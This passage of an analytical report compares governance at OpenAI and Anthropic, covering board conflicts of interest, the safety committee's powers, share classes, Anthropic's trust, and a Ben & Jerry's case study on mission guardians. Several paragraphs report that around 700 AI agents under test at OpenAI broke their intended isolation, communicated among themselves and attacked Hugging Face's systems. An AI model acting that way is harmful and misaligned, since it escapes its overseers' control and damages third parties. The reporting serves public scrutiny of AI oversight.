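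It rose to nine in July 2026, when OpenAI added two finance executives to both boards. David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors then had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it rules out only employees and managers and otherwise lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

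The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* gives a more troubling example. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally held equity. A director who profits from OpenAI's spending on computing has a reason not to want development to slow, even if the contract itself was sound.

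OpenAI's October 2025 bylaws also raised the vote needed to dismiss its chief executive, from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board to two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. His claim is reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). With eight such directors, dismissal would take six votes. This threshold would not have saved Altman in 2023, when all three outside directors voted against him. Today's larger board, with so many business ties, is probably a bigger obstacle to dismissing him than the new rule. The Foundation could get round the rule by first replacing the company's directors, but many of the votes for that would have to come from the same people.

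### What the committee has done with its powers

The best evidence that the SSC has real authority comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the company had not pushed back. The committee therefore does more than approve management's proposals. But his account does not specify which models the committee delayed, for how long, or at what cost to the company. Management may accept a short delay but still resist an order to withhold a model altogether. A later section discusses whether the committee had any part in the pauses of 2026.

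In July 2026, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to keep isolated attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's approval right might have prevented it, because the committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them.

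The committee could have used that right only if it knew about the problem. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that agents were communicating with one another, but did not understand why this mattered. In late June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that OpenAI did not have to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC any of this. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

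The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had given them any dedicated staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive. When Musk's lawyers asked Taylor whether the Foundation employed people for safety research, he replied that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". That is a strange way for its chairman to describe the body that is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety, although the question was about research and the Foundation is not a laboratory.

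The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to the SSC on September 9, which should help with the committee's lack of expertise. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later tested frontier models for the US government. The Foundation presented him as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. He is still a government adviser, but in that role he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

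*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) explains why he joined. He estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stresses that these figures are subjective. He fears that AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research, and that capabilities would then improve much faster than safety. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He describes his decision as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asks the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

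The *OpenAI Report Card* was more critical, and found that the appointment looked more like public relations than "proactive governance". It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Since OpenAI openly describes the overlap between its boards, the disagreement is mainly about whether directors can serve both organisations faithfully, rather than about the facts.

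Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, takes a position between them. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she said of directors who also sit on the company's board that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also pointed out that companies have to publish so little that outsiders struggle to judge their governance.

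Aprill's view fits the evidence best. The Foundation has far more power than the December 2024 plan would have left it, and the SSC has used some of that power. But most of the evidence that it has done so comes from one witness in a lawsuit that OpenAI did not want. The memorandum requires the company to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked that the report include when the SSC intervened, what staff the SSC has and how it learns of incidents. Those details would show much more about the Foundation's authority in practice than another statement of its legal rights.

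### Who can enforce the terms

The memorandum is an agreement between Bonta's office and the nonprofit, and neither can end it alone. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Jennings can act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries in Delaware, and after the deal she warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The attorneys general can also intervene if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission, for example by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The public, whom the mission is meant to benefit, is not a party to the agreement.

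Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued as a private plaintiff to challenge its conversion to a for-profit company. Shortly before the trial, he said he would also seek Altman's removal as chief executive (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). The verdict in May 2026 went against him, leaving Altman in his post and the new structure in place.

The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI keeps its promises to the two states, or whether the SSC does its job well. The memorandum provides that it does not settle either party's rights in any other litigation, and Bonta reserved all of his rights. Musk's defeat therefore did not prevent the states from bringing their own cases. The trial also made evidence public that the states' settlement had not, including Kolter's account of the delays.

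California brought its own case six months later. Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and soon served a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. On November 16 he sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

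California Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued both the Foundation and the company for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He could bring the same kinds of claims against an AI company that no nonprofit controls. If he wins, a judge may impose safeguards that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already had the power to require.

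The suit also suggests that Bonta has lost confidence in the arrangement he negotiated. In October 2025 he said that the concessions he had won ensured "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He now blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Under the memorandum, the company's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter and provide timely information about its operations, but if the accusation is fair, he did not learn enough from those meetings.

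### What a share listing could change

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, but it had not settled on a date for the sale (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Brockman has since said he thinks the company will be ready to list in 2027 (Sostav, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian report that relays Reuters). Because the filing is confidential, investors and the public cannot yet see what it contains about control. Not For Private Gain found no amendment to the company's charter between the restructuring and September 2026.

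A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it could make it easier for other shareholders to remove them. If new share issues or sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, the other shareholders would need about 78% of the remaining shares to remove a director, instead of 90%. They could dismiss up to three of the company's nine directors in a year. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, who would know why their predecessors had been removed.

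The SSC's approval right is more vulnerable because it rests on a contract between two organisations with mostly the same directors. The two organisations could rewrite it before a listing to reassure investors. The Foundation would have to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it would not need his permission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this contract and the Class N rights will remain in force after a listing. The Foundation's board decides whether to keep them, and nine of its eleven directors would also be directors of the newly listed company.

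## How trustees, founders and employees share votes at Anthropic

Most of the people who choose OpenAI's directors are themselves directors of the company. Anthropic gives the power to choose most of its directors to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who are outsiders with no financial stake in the company. But Anthropic's seven co-founders and its employees also hold special voting shares, and together they may be able to overrule the trustees.

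Anthropic completed this arrangement just before it sold shares to the public. According to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026), the company priced the shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in the prospectus, which divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
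|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
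| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust is the oldest of the special arrangements. Anthropic created the trust's Class T stock in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round. The trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

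The founders' share came much later. Anthropic has published seven drafts of its prospectus, and the first did not include the share, as Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) points out. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two unnamed people who said the company was preparing it. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the share. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) compared the plan to the one that keeps the founders of Palantir, a data-analysis company, in control. The shareholders presumably agreed, since the share was in place at the listing.

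The founders needed a special share because they own only a small part of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each of them, including some stock options, for a total of about 1.7 billion. The valuation in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) implies that Anthropic has about 13.1 billion shares, so the seven founders together own roughly 13%. Selling more shares to the public will reduce that percentage but not the voting power of Class F, which adjusts at each vote to stay at 50.1%.

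Class N shares, held by Google and Amazon, let business partners invest without gaining influence over elections. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of them at the time of the listing, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. At $83 a share, that is a little over 2% of the company. The shares generally convert to Class A, gaining votes, when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%.

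Class E gives employees a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and published a close reading of the prospectus, says votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares employees have pledged to charity. An early employee who has pledged a fortune would therefore have far more votes than a recent hire. This may favour people who care more about the mission than the share price, but it also favours people wealthy enough to pledge a lot.

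*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the matters employees vote on as "specified protections". This suggests Class E exists to guard parts of the company's structure. It does not appear to give staff a vote on a model release or a military contract.

### Electing a director

Suppose Anthropic's board has seven seats and four belong to Class T. When one of those four falls vacant, the trustees choose the new director, and neither the founders nor the public have a vote. The trustees can also remove a Class T director. But Mowshowitz notes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest, and the prospectus says only that the trust "generally" has these powers.

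The other three seats go to a general vote. A candidate backed by Founder LLC wins by 50.1% to 49.9% even if all Class A votes go to someone else. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the prospectus's warning that buyers of Class A shares cannot swing an election "regardless of how they vote". The trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The directors it elected could dismiss him if they voted together, because they are a majority of the board. But directors must use their own judgment rather than follow the trustees' orders. If they refused, the trustees would have to replace some of them and hope that the new directors acted differently.

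To stop a model release, the trustees would likewise have to persuade the directors or replace them, because the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Under the 2023 rules, the trust has a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. OpenAI's old board got no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch. But if management releases a model without asking the board, there may be no board action to trigger the notice.

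The founders also have influence on the board. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs the board. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust, which is run by outsiders, has that power, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, KSL reports.

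### Voting on a shareholder proposal

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic let an outside laboratory test every model before release. The trust and the holders of Class E shares cannot vote on an ordinary proposal like this. The seven founders first vote among themselves, with one vote each, and four votes normally decide how Founder LLC votes. If four founders oppose the proposal, it fails, even if the other three and every other shareholder support it.

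The founders might also fail to reach a majority, for example if three are for, three are against and one abstains. Class F then generally follows the Class A vote, provided that enough Class A shares take part, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If 60% of Class A votes favour the proposal, 60% of Class F votes do too, and it passes. Public shareholders therefore decide the outcome only when the founders fail to reach a majority. Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, so deadlock is more likely on those.

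The founders also vote their own Class A shares, and they can vote them differently from the Class F shares. If all seven agreed, they would have at least about 57% of the total vote, because they also hold about 13% of the remaining votes. Rijo found in the documents filed with the prospectus that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. Even so, he cannot outvote the other founders inside Founder LLC, unlike founders who alone control most of the votes at their companies.

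Not everyone who helped start the company has a say. Ben Mann has worked there since January 2021 and, according to the prospectus, is often called a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was "still fair" to describe him as a co-founder. As an employee outside the founders' group, he would presumably be eligible for Class E shares instead.

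Even if this proposal won the vote, the board could decline to follow it, because shareholder proposals about how to run a company are usually only requests. But a board that ignored the holders of 50.1% of the votes would risk losing the directors they elect.

### Changing or ending the trust

Delaware's default rules would make it very difficult to take away the trust's powers. The board must first propose any amendment to the charter, and the trust chooses most of the board. Shareholders then vote on it, but the holders of a class of stock also vote separately if the amendment would harm that class's special rights. The trust holds all the Class T stock, so it could block such an amendment.

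Anthropic deliberately weakened that protection when it designed the trust in 2023. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. The company regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct it.

According to earlier reports, removing the trust requires 85% of shareholder voting power. If that rule applied unchanged to the general votes at the listing, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points. To get them, they would have to win about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own, so anyone who held just over 30% of those votes could block the removal.

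Mowshowitz reads the new prospectus differently, concluding that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He does not mention any need for outside investors. Founders and employees probably do not own enough Class A shares to reach 85% by themselves, so if he is right, either Anthropic has replaced the old threshold or Class E carries a lot of weight in this vote. Libnanews reports only that, in the final prospectus, Class T has its own conditions for amendment. The current threshold is therefore uncertain and may not be 85%.

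It also matters how Anthropic counts the votes. If the founders and the employees must each approve a change, the employees have a veto and can protect the trustees from the founders. If the company adds their votes together, the founders might need only a few employees on their side, or none.

On either reading, outside investors can no longer end the trust without the founders' help. All the Class A shares have 49.9% of the general vote, well short of the required 85%, and Mowshowitz's route depends on the founders. Anthropic's new share classes have probably made the trust safer from investors but more vulnerable to the people who run the company.

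If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei for refusing to delay a dangerous model, the founders could not vote him back in, because Class F elects only a minority of the board. They would first have to change the trust, and they would apparently need the employees' votes to do that. OpenAI's staff reversed a similar decision in 2023 by threatening to leave together. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, but they might also be able to help the founders by voting, without giving anything up. A sensible trustee would want to know what the staff thought before backing such a dismissal.

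### What the trust has done so far

The trust was slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. It elected its first, software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024 and its second, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025. It gained a majority on the board only in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. For almost three years after Anthropic created Class T, the other directors could outvote those the trust had chosen.

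The delay may simply reflect how hard it is to find experienced directors with no conflicts of interest. But it was still a problem, because a trust meant to restrain a fast-growing company needs its directors in place before a dispute begins. Appointing several new ones during a dispute would look like a takeover.

The trustees have also changed. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND research organisation, had already stepped down. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.

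Little is known about what the trustees have said in private. They reportedly advised Anthropic on the release of Claude Mythos, a model it offers only to vetted organisations. If so, they knew about an important release early enough to comment on it, which is necessary for any influence over it. But they had no vote on the release, and management could have ignored them. It would also be hard to tell whether their advice changed the plan or endorsed it. This account is therefore better evidence that management consults the trustees than that the trustees can make management act against its wishes.

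### The case against the trust, and for it

The title of the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reflects a long-standing criticism that the trust might be unable to do anything against the company's wishes. A commenter on the post describes two ways a governance body can fail. It may be "ineffective by design", so that anyone who read its rules could predict its failure, or its rules may look sound but its members may fail to use them.

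Anthropic did not at first disclose how large a majority of shareholders could override the trustees, so critics could not easily judge the design. The listing has partly resolved this complaint, since a company that sells shares to the public must publish its charter. But the new rules may allow the founders and employees to override the trustees, which gives critics a different reason to worry.

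Critics also object that Anthropic's board, which included founders, chose the first trustees. The trustees have since chosen their own successors, so the founders' influence should weaken with time. But people often choose successors who resemble themselves, and the first trustees all had the founders' approval, so they were unlikely to include a sceptic.

The lack of technical expertise is a more serious problem. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the original trustees, and Mowshowitz says that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members, according to KSL, are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from years in an industry that must test its products before selling them. But neither man is an AI researcher, and if Anthropic's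 scientists told them that a model was safe, they would struggle to check.

The trustees can choose honest and independent directors without understanding every safety test, but someone overseeing management has to be able to question its evidence. If the trustees rely on the directors and the directors rely on management, then management has most of the real authority over technical questions, much as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Adding an alignment researcher to the board or the trustees, or hiring independent technical staff, would help more than changing the voting rules again.

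Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that directors need "accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public benefit when a decision has consequences far beyond the company. Ordinary shareholders would reward directors for raising profits, but the trustees have no such reason to because they own no shares. This is a good argument for having a trust even if the trustees rarely intervene, since a director who knows who elected her may behave differently.

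Anthropic's case for the founders' share depends more on trusting particular people. The prospectus calls the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know far more about AI than the trustees, and they left OpenAI together in 2020 to pursue their own approach to safety. Class F also helps them resist investors who want a risky model released sooner. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the structure could make an unwanted merger harder and that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

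But the founders have a large financial stake in Anthropic. At the listing price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, before the cost of exercising any options. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, The Straits Times reports, but each would still have about $4 billion. They also want Anthropic to succeed and have to defend their own decisions. Class F protects the mission from outside investors only as long as the founders remain committed to it, and it doesn't help the trust if they change their minds.

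### What changes when the founders leave

Class F has no expiry date. If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic waits another 450 days and then takes back the share without payment, which ends the class. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end it.

Before that point, power could become more concentrated. The remaining founders decide by majority, so if only three were left, any two could normally direct 50.1% of the general vote. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the three, they could direct that share together, whereas today they need at least two of the other five founders.

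Once Class F is gone, the public gains real votes through Class A, whose holders decide general questions and elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust still chooses most of the board if Class T is in place. Class E expires along with Class F, so employees lose their formal votes, however many still work there. Mowshowitz reads this as removing both groups that could overrule the trust, and he expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. That overstates its role, since the trustees would still have no authority over management, but they would choose most of the directors without a rival group of insiders who might change the rules.

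The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. This would make little difference while the trust chose a majority of directors. But if the trust lost its shares or Anthropic abolished them, a hostile buyer would normally have to win two annual elections to take control of the board.

Anthropic says it planned for such events to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This is sensible because a structure that works under its founders may fail under their successors. Jesse Fried, a law professor, made a similar point about OpenAI to Fortune (2026). The next section considers his argument that guardians protect a mission better when someone can remove them. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission gained control of Class T, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit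 provisions, but only shareholders could sue to enforce them.

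## Whether directors whom investors cannot remove protect a mission

Anthropic's shareholders can change its trust with enough votes, but OpenAI's investors cannot remove the Foundation's directors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that Anthropic made the better choice. They study mission guardians, people not chosen by a company's investors who can put its stated purpose above those investors' wishes. By their count, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was the only company with such guardians before OpenAI, and its guardians damaged both the company's owner and their own cause.

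### How guardians could defeat their own mission

Critics usually expect guardians to do too little. A company needs investors' money, and its founders and staff often hold shares, so the guardians come under constant pressure to put growth first. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians can also do too much. Their argument has four steps:

1. Guardians answer to nobody. They choose their own successors, and investors cannot replace them.
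2. No pay scheme can reward them for doing the job well. A company can tie a manager's bonus to profit, but there is no agreed measure of benefit to humanity.
3. They bear none of the costs they impose. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who founded Ben & Jerry's, were once its largest shareholders, so they lost money whenever they gave up profit for a cause. Later directors could spend the owner's money without losing any of their own.
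4. Other people can fight back. Owners, staff and customers have powers that guardians do not control, and their response may leave the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

Fried and Reiter call the combined result, harm to investors and to the mission, "double trouble".

The first three steps show only that guardians might act badly. Judges with life tenure also answer to nobody and bear none of the consequences of their rulings, and most people regard that as a protection, though judges must give reasons and higher courts can overturn them. The fourth step matters most, because it would give even someone who cares only about the mission a reason to distrust guardians. It depends almost entirely on what happened at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

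### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it famous for progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 Unilever bought it. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to an 11-member board to which it appointed only two directors. The other nine elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

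The agreement made the board responsible for the company's social mission. The directors could also block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the board's directors never had formal authority over the whole company.

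For about two decades the two sides settled their differences in private. That ended with a dispute over Avi Zinger, who had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory Israel captured in 1967, including the West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling, apparently because Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers based on location.

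On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board publicly objected that it had not agreed to that promise.

More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including New York, whose fund held $111 million of Unilever's shares. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued both companies, and other plaintiffs brought class actions in Israel and the United States.

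In June 2022 Unilever overrode the board and settled with Zinger. It gave him the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, though not the English trademarks, and everything else he needed to keep selling in Israel and the disputed territory indefinitely. He had previously needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, so the directors had turned a temporary arrangement into a permanent one.

The directors sued in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, with Unilever's consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and later increased this commitment to $2 million a year for at least ten years. These concessions were real but did not last. Unilever refused Mittal's first choice of recipients, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024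 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and censored their statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the allegations.

By then Unilever had decided to spin off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which it did in December 2025. Fried and Reiter say the spin-off protects Unilever from any further harm by the guardians. That is slightly too strong, since Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

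Magnum soon forced out all the guardians. It changed the bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, only the owner's two appointees remained.

Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth on August 21. He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules.

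Days later, the company named three new directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The founders have since explored moving the brand into employee ownership, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

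It is unclear whether the social mission has outlasted the old board. Cohen says Magnum is on course to destroy the brand. The company replies that it has recently taken stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and in August it promoted a new flavour with the slogan "Fudge Fascism" (Food Processing's *Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New Social Activism* (2026)). Activism helps sell this ice cream, so even a purely commercial owner has some reason to continue it. But the owner now has much more say over which causes are too costly.

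### What the dispute cost Unilever's shareholders

Fried and Reiter write that a fall in Unilever's shares around the time of the announcement about Israel reduced its market value by almost $10 billion. The figure appears to come from a drop of up to 6% in a company worth about $150 billion, which is $9 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the drop attributed it to rising commodity prices squeezing profit margins. The report appeared on July 22, three days after the announcement, so investors had already had time to react to the news about Israel.

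Gioino gives larger numbers: a fall of 8% in the first week, more than a fifth over six months, and a total loss of $20 billion to $26 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a fifth of $150 billion is $30 billion. Many other things can also affect a share price over six months. In January 2022, for example, news emerged that Unilever had tried to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The attempt failed and was unpopular with investors.

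A better test would compare Unilever's shares with those of similar companies between the announcement and the results. Neither Gioino nor Fried and Reiter report this comparison. The state divestments probably caused little of the fall, because $1 billion is less than 1% of Unilever's value and other investors bought the shares. The dispute may have cost shareholders something, but most of the loss probably had other causes.

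The resignation of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, is also weak evidence. Reuters linked it to the GSK bid and the arrival of the activist investor Nelson Peltz. Peltz had told Jope to end the boycott, but his fund generally buys into companies it thinks are performing badly.

The better-documented costs are years of litigation, bad publicity and the settlement payments. According to Unilever, at least nine states still had the company or Ben & Jerry's on their boycott lists in March 2025. These costs are much smaller than $10 billion. OpenAI's investors came close to a far greater loss in 2023, but Altman returned and the company's valuation later rose about tenfold. The evidence that guardians failed at their own aims is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ruined investors.

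### The case for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a kill switch, a rule that lets a large enough majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians. Anthropic put one in its trust's terms in 2023, and its advisers called it "a kind of failsafe". Fried and Reiter expect shareholders to use it rarely, because guardians who know they can lose their posts will avoid decisions that nearly all shareholders would consider unreasonable. The guardians can still make decisions that many shareholders merely dislike, because the required majority is large. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off when investors strongly oppose their plans.

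Guardians may also back off when they are right. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. But they don't expect a supermajority to remove guardians for protecting humanity from a real danger, and they think shareholders who wanted to remove them might fear public criticism or government intervention.

This is too optimistic, because shareholders can profit from a risk that is bad for everyone else. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company's shareholders $100 billion. The release also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $50 trillion and destroy the company, which is worth $1 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $500 billion, so the guardians should stop the release. But the shareholders' expected loss is only $10 billion, so they gain $90 billion on average if the company goes ahead. They would have a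 good financial reason to dismiss guardians who blocked the release.

Large funds that own shares across the economy would lose more in a disaster and might support the guardians. But shareholders would have to judge the risk, probably without seeing the test results that worried the guardians. The guardians might give way before anyone called a vote, and outsiders would then never learn that the threat of dismissal had changed a decision.

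Delaying the guardians' removal would answer part of the objection. If a vote to remove them took effect only after six months, they could hold back a dangerous model in the meantime, and shareholders could still remove guardians who repeatedly made bad decisions. The delay would need to be long enough for outsiders to examine the risk.

Who controls the switch also matters. Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's listing and assumed that its investors controlled it. Since the listing, nobody can use it without the founders' agreement. The founders could protect the trustees from shareholders who want faster growth, but they also run the company that the trustees are supposed to check.

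Directors whom investors cannot remove are not completely protected from investor pressure. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure lowered its valuation when it went public, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement. A board that expects such a request might also become more cautious about angering investors.

### What three cases can show

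Fried and Reiter find only three companies that combine investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. Two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had no kill switch, and both had a public crisis. Anthropic, which has a kill switch, has not had a crisis, but its arrangement is only about three and a half years old. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis and OpenAI about four, which is one crisis for every 12 or 13 years of operation. At that rate, a company with no kill switch would have about a three in four chance of going three and a half years without a crisis, so Anthropic's record is weak evidence that the switch works. Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, though they are confident that its switch lowers the risk.

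Counting crises also makes guardians look less effective than they are, because it leaves out whatever they achieve privately. In 2008 Ben & Jerry's chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and betray the company's mission, and by their account Unilever agreed to keep it open. This became widely known only because the directors described it in their 2022 lawsuit. The public learned that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for two models to be delayed only because its chair testified in court.

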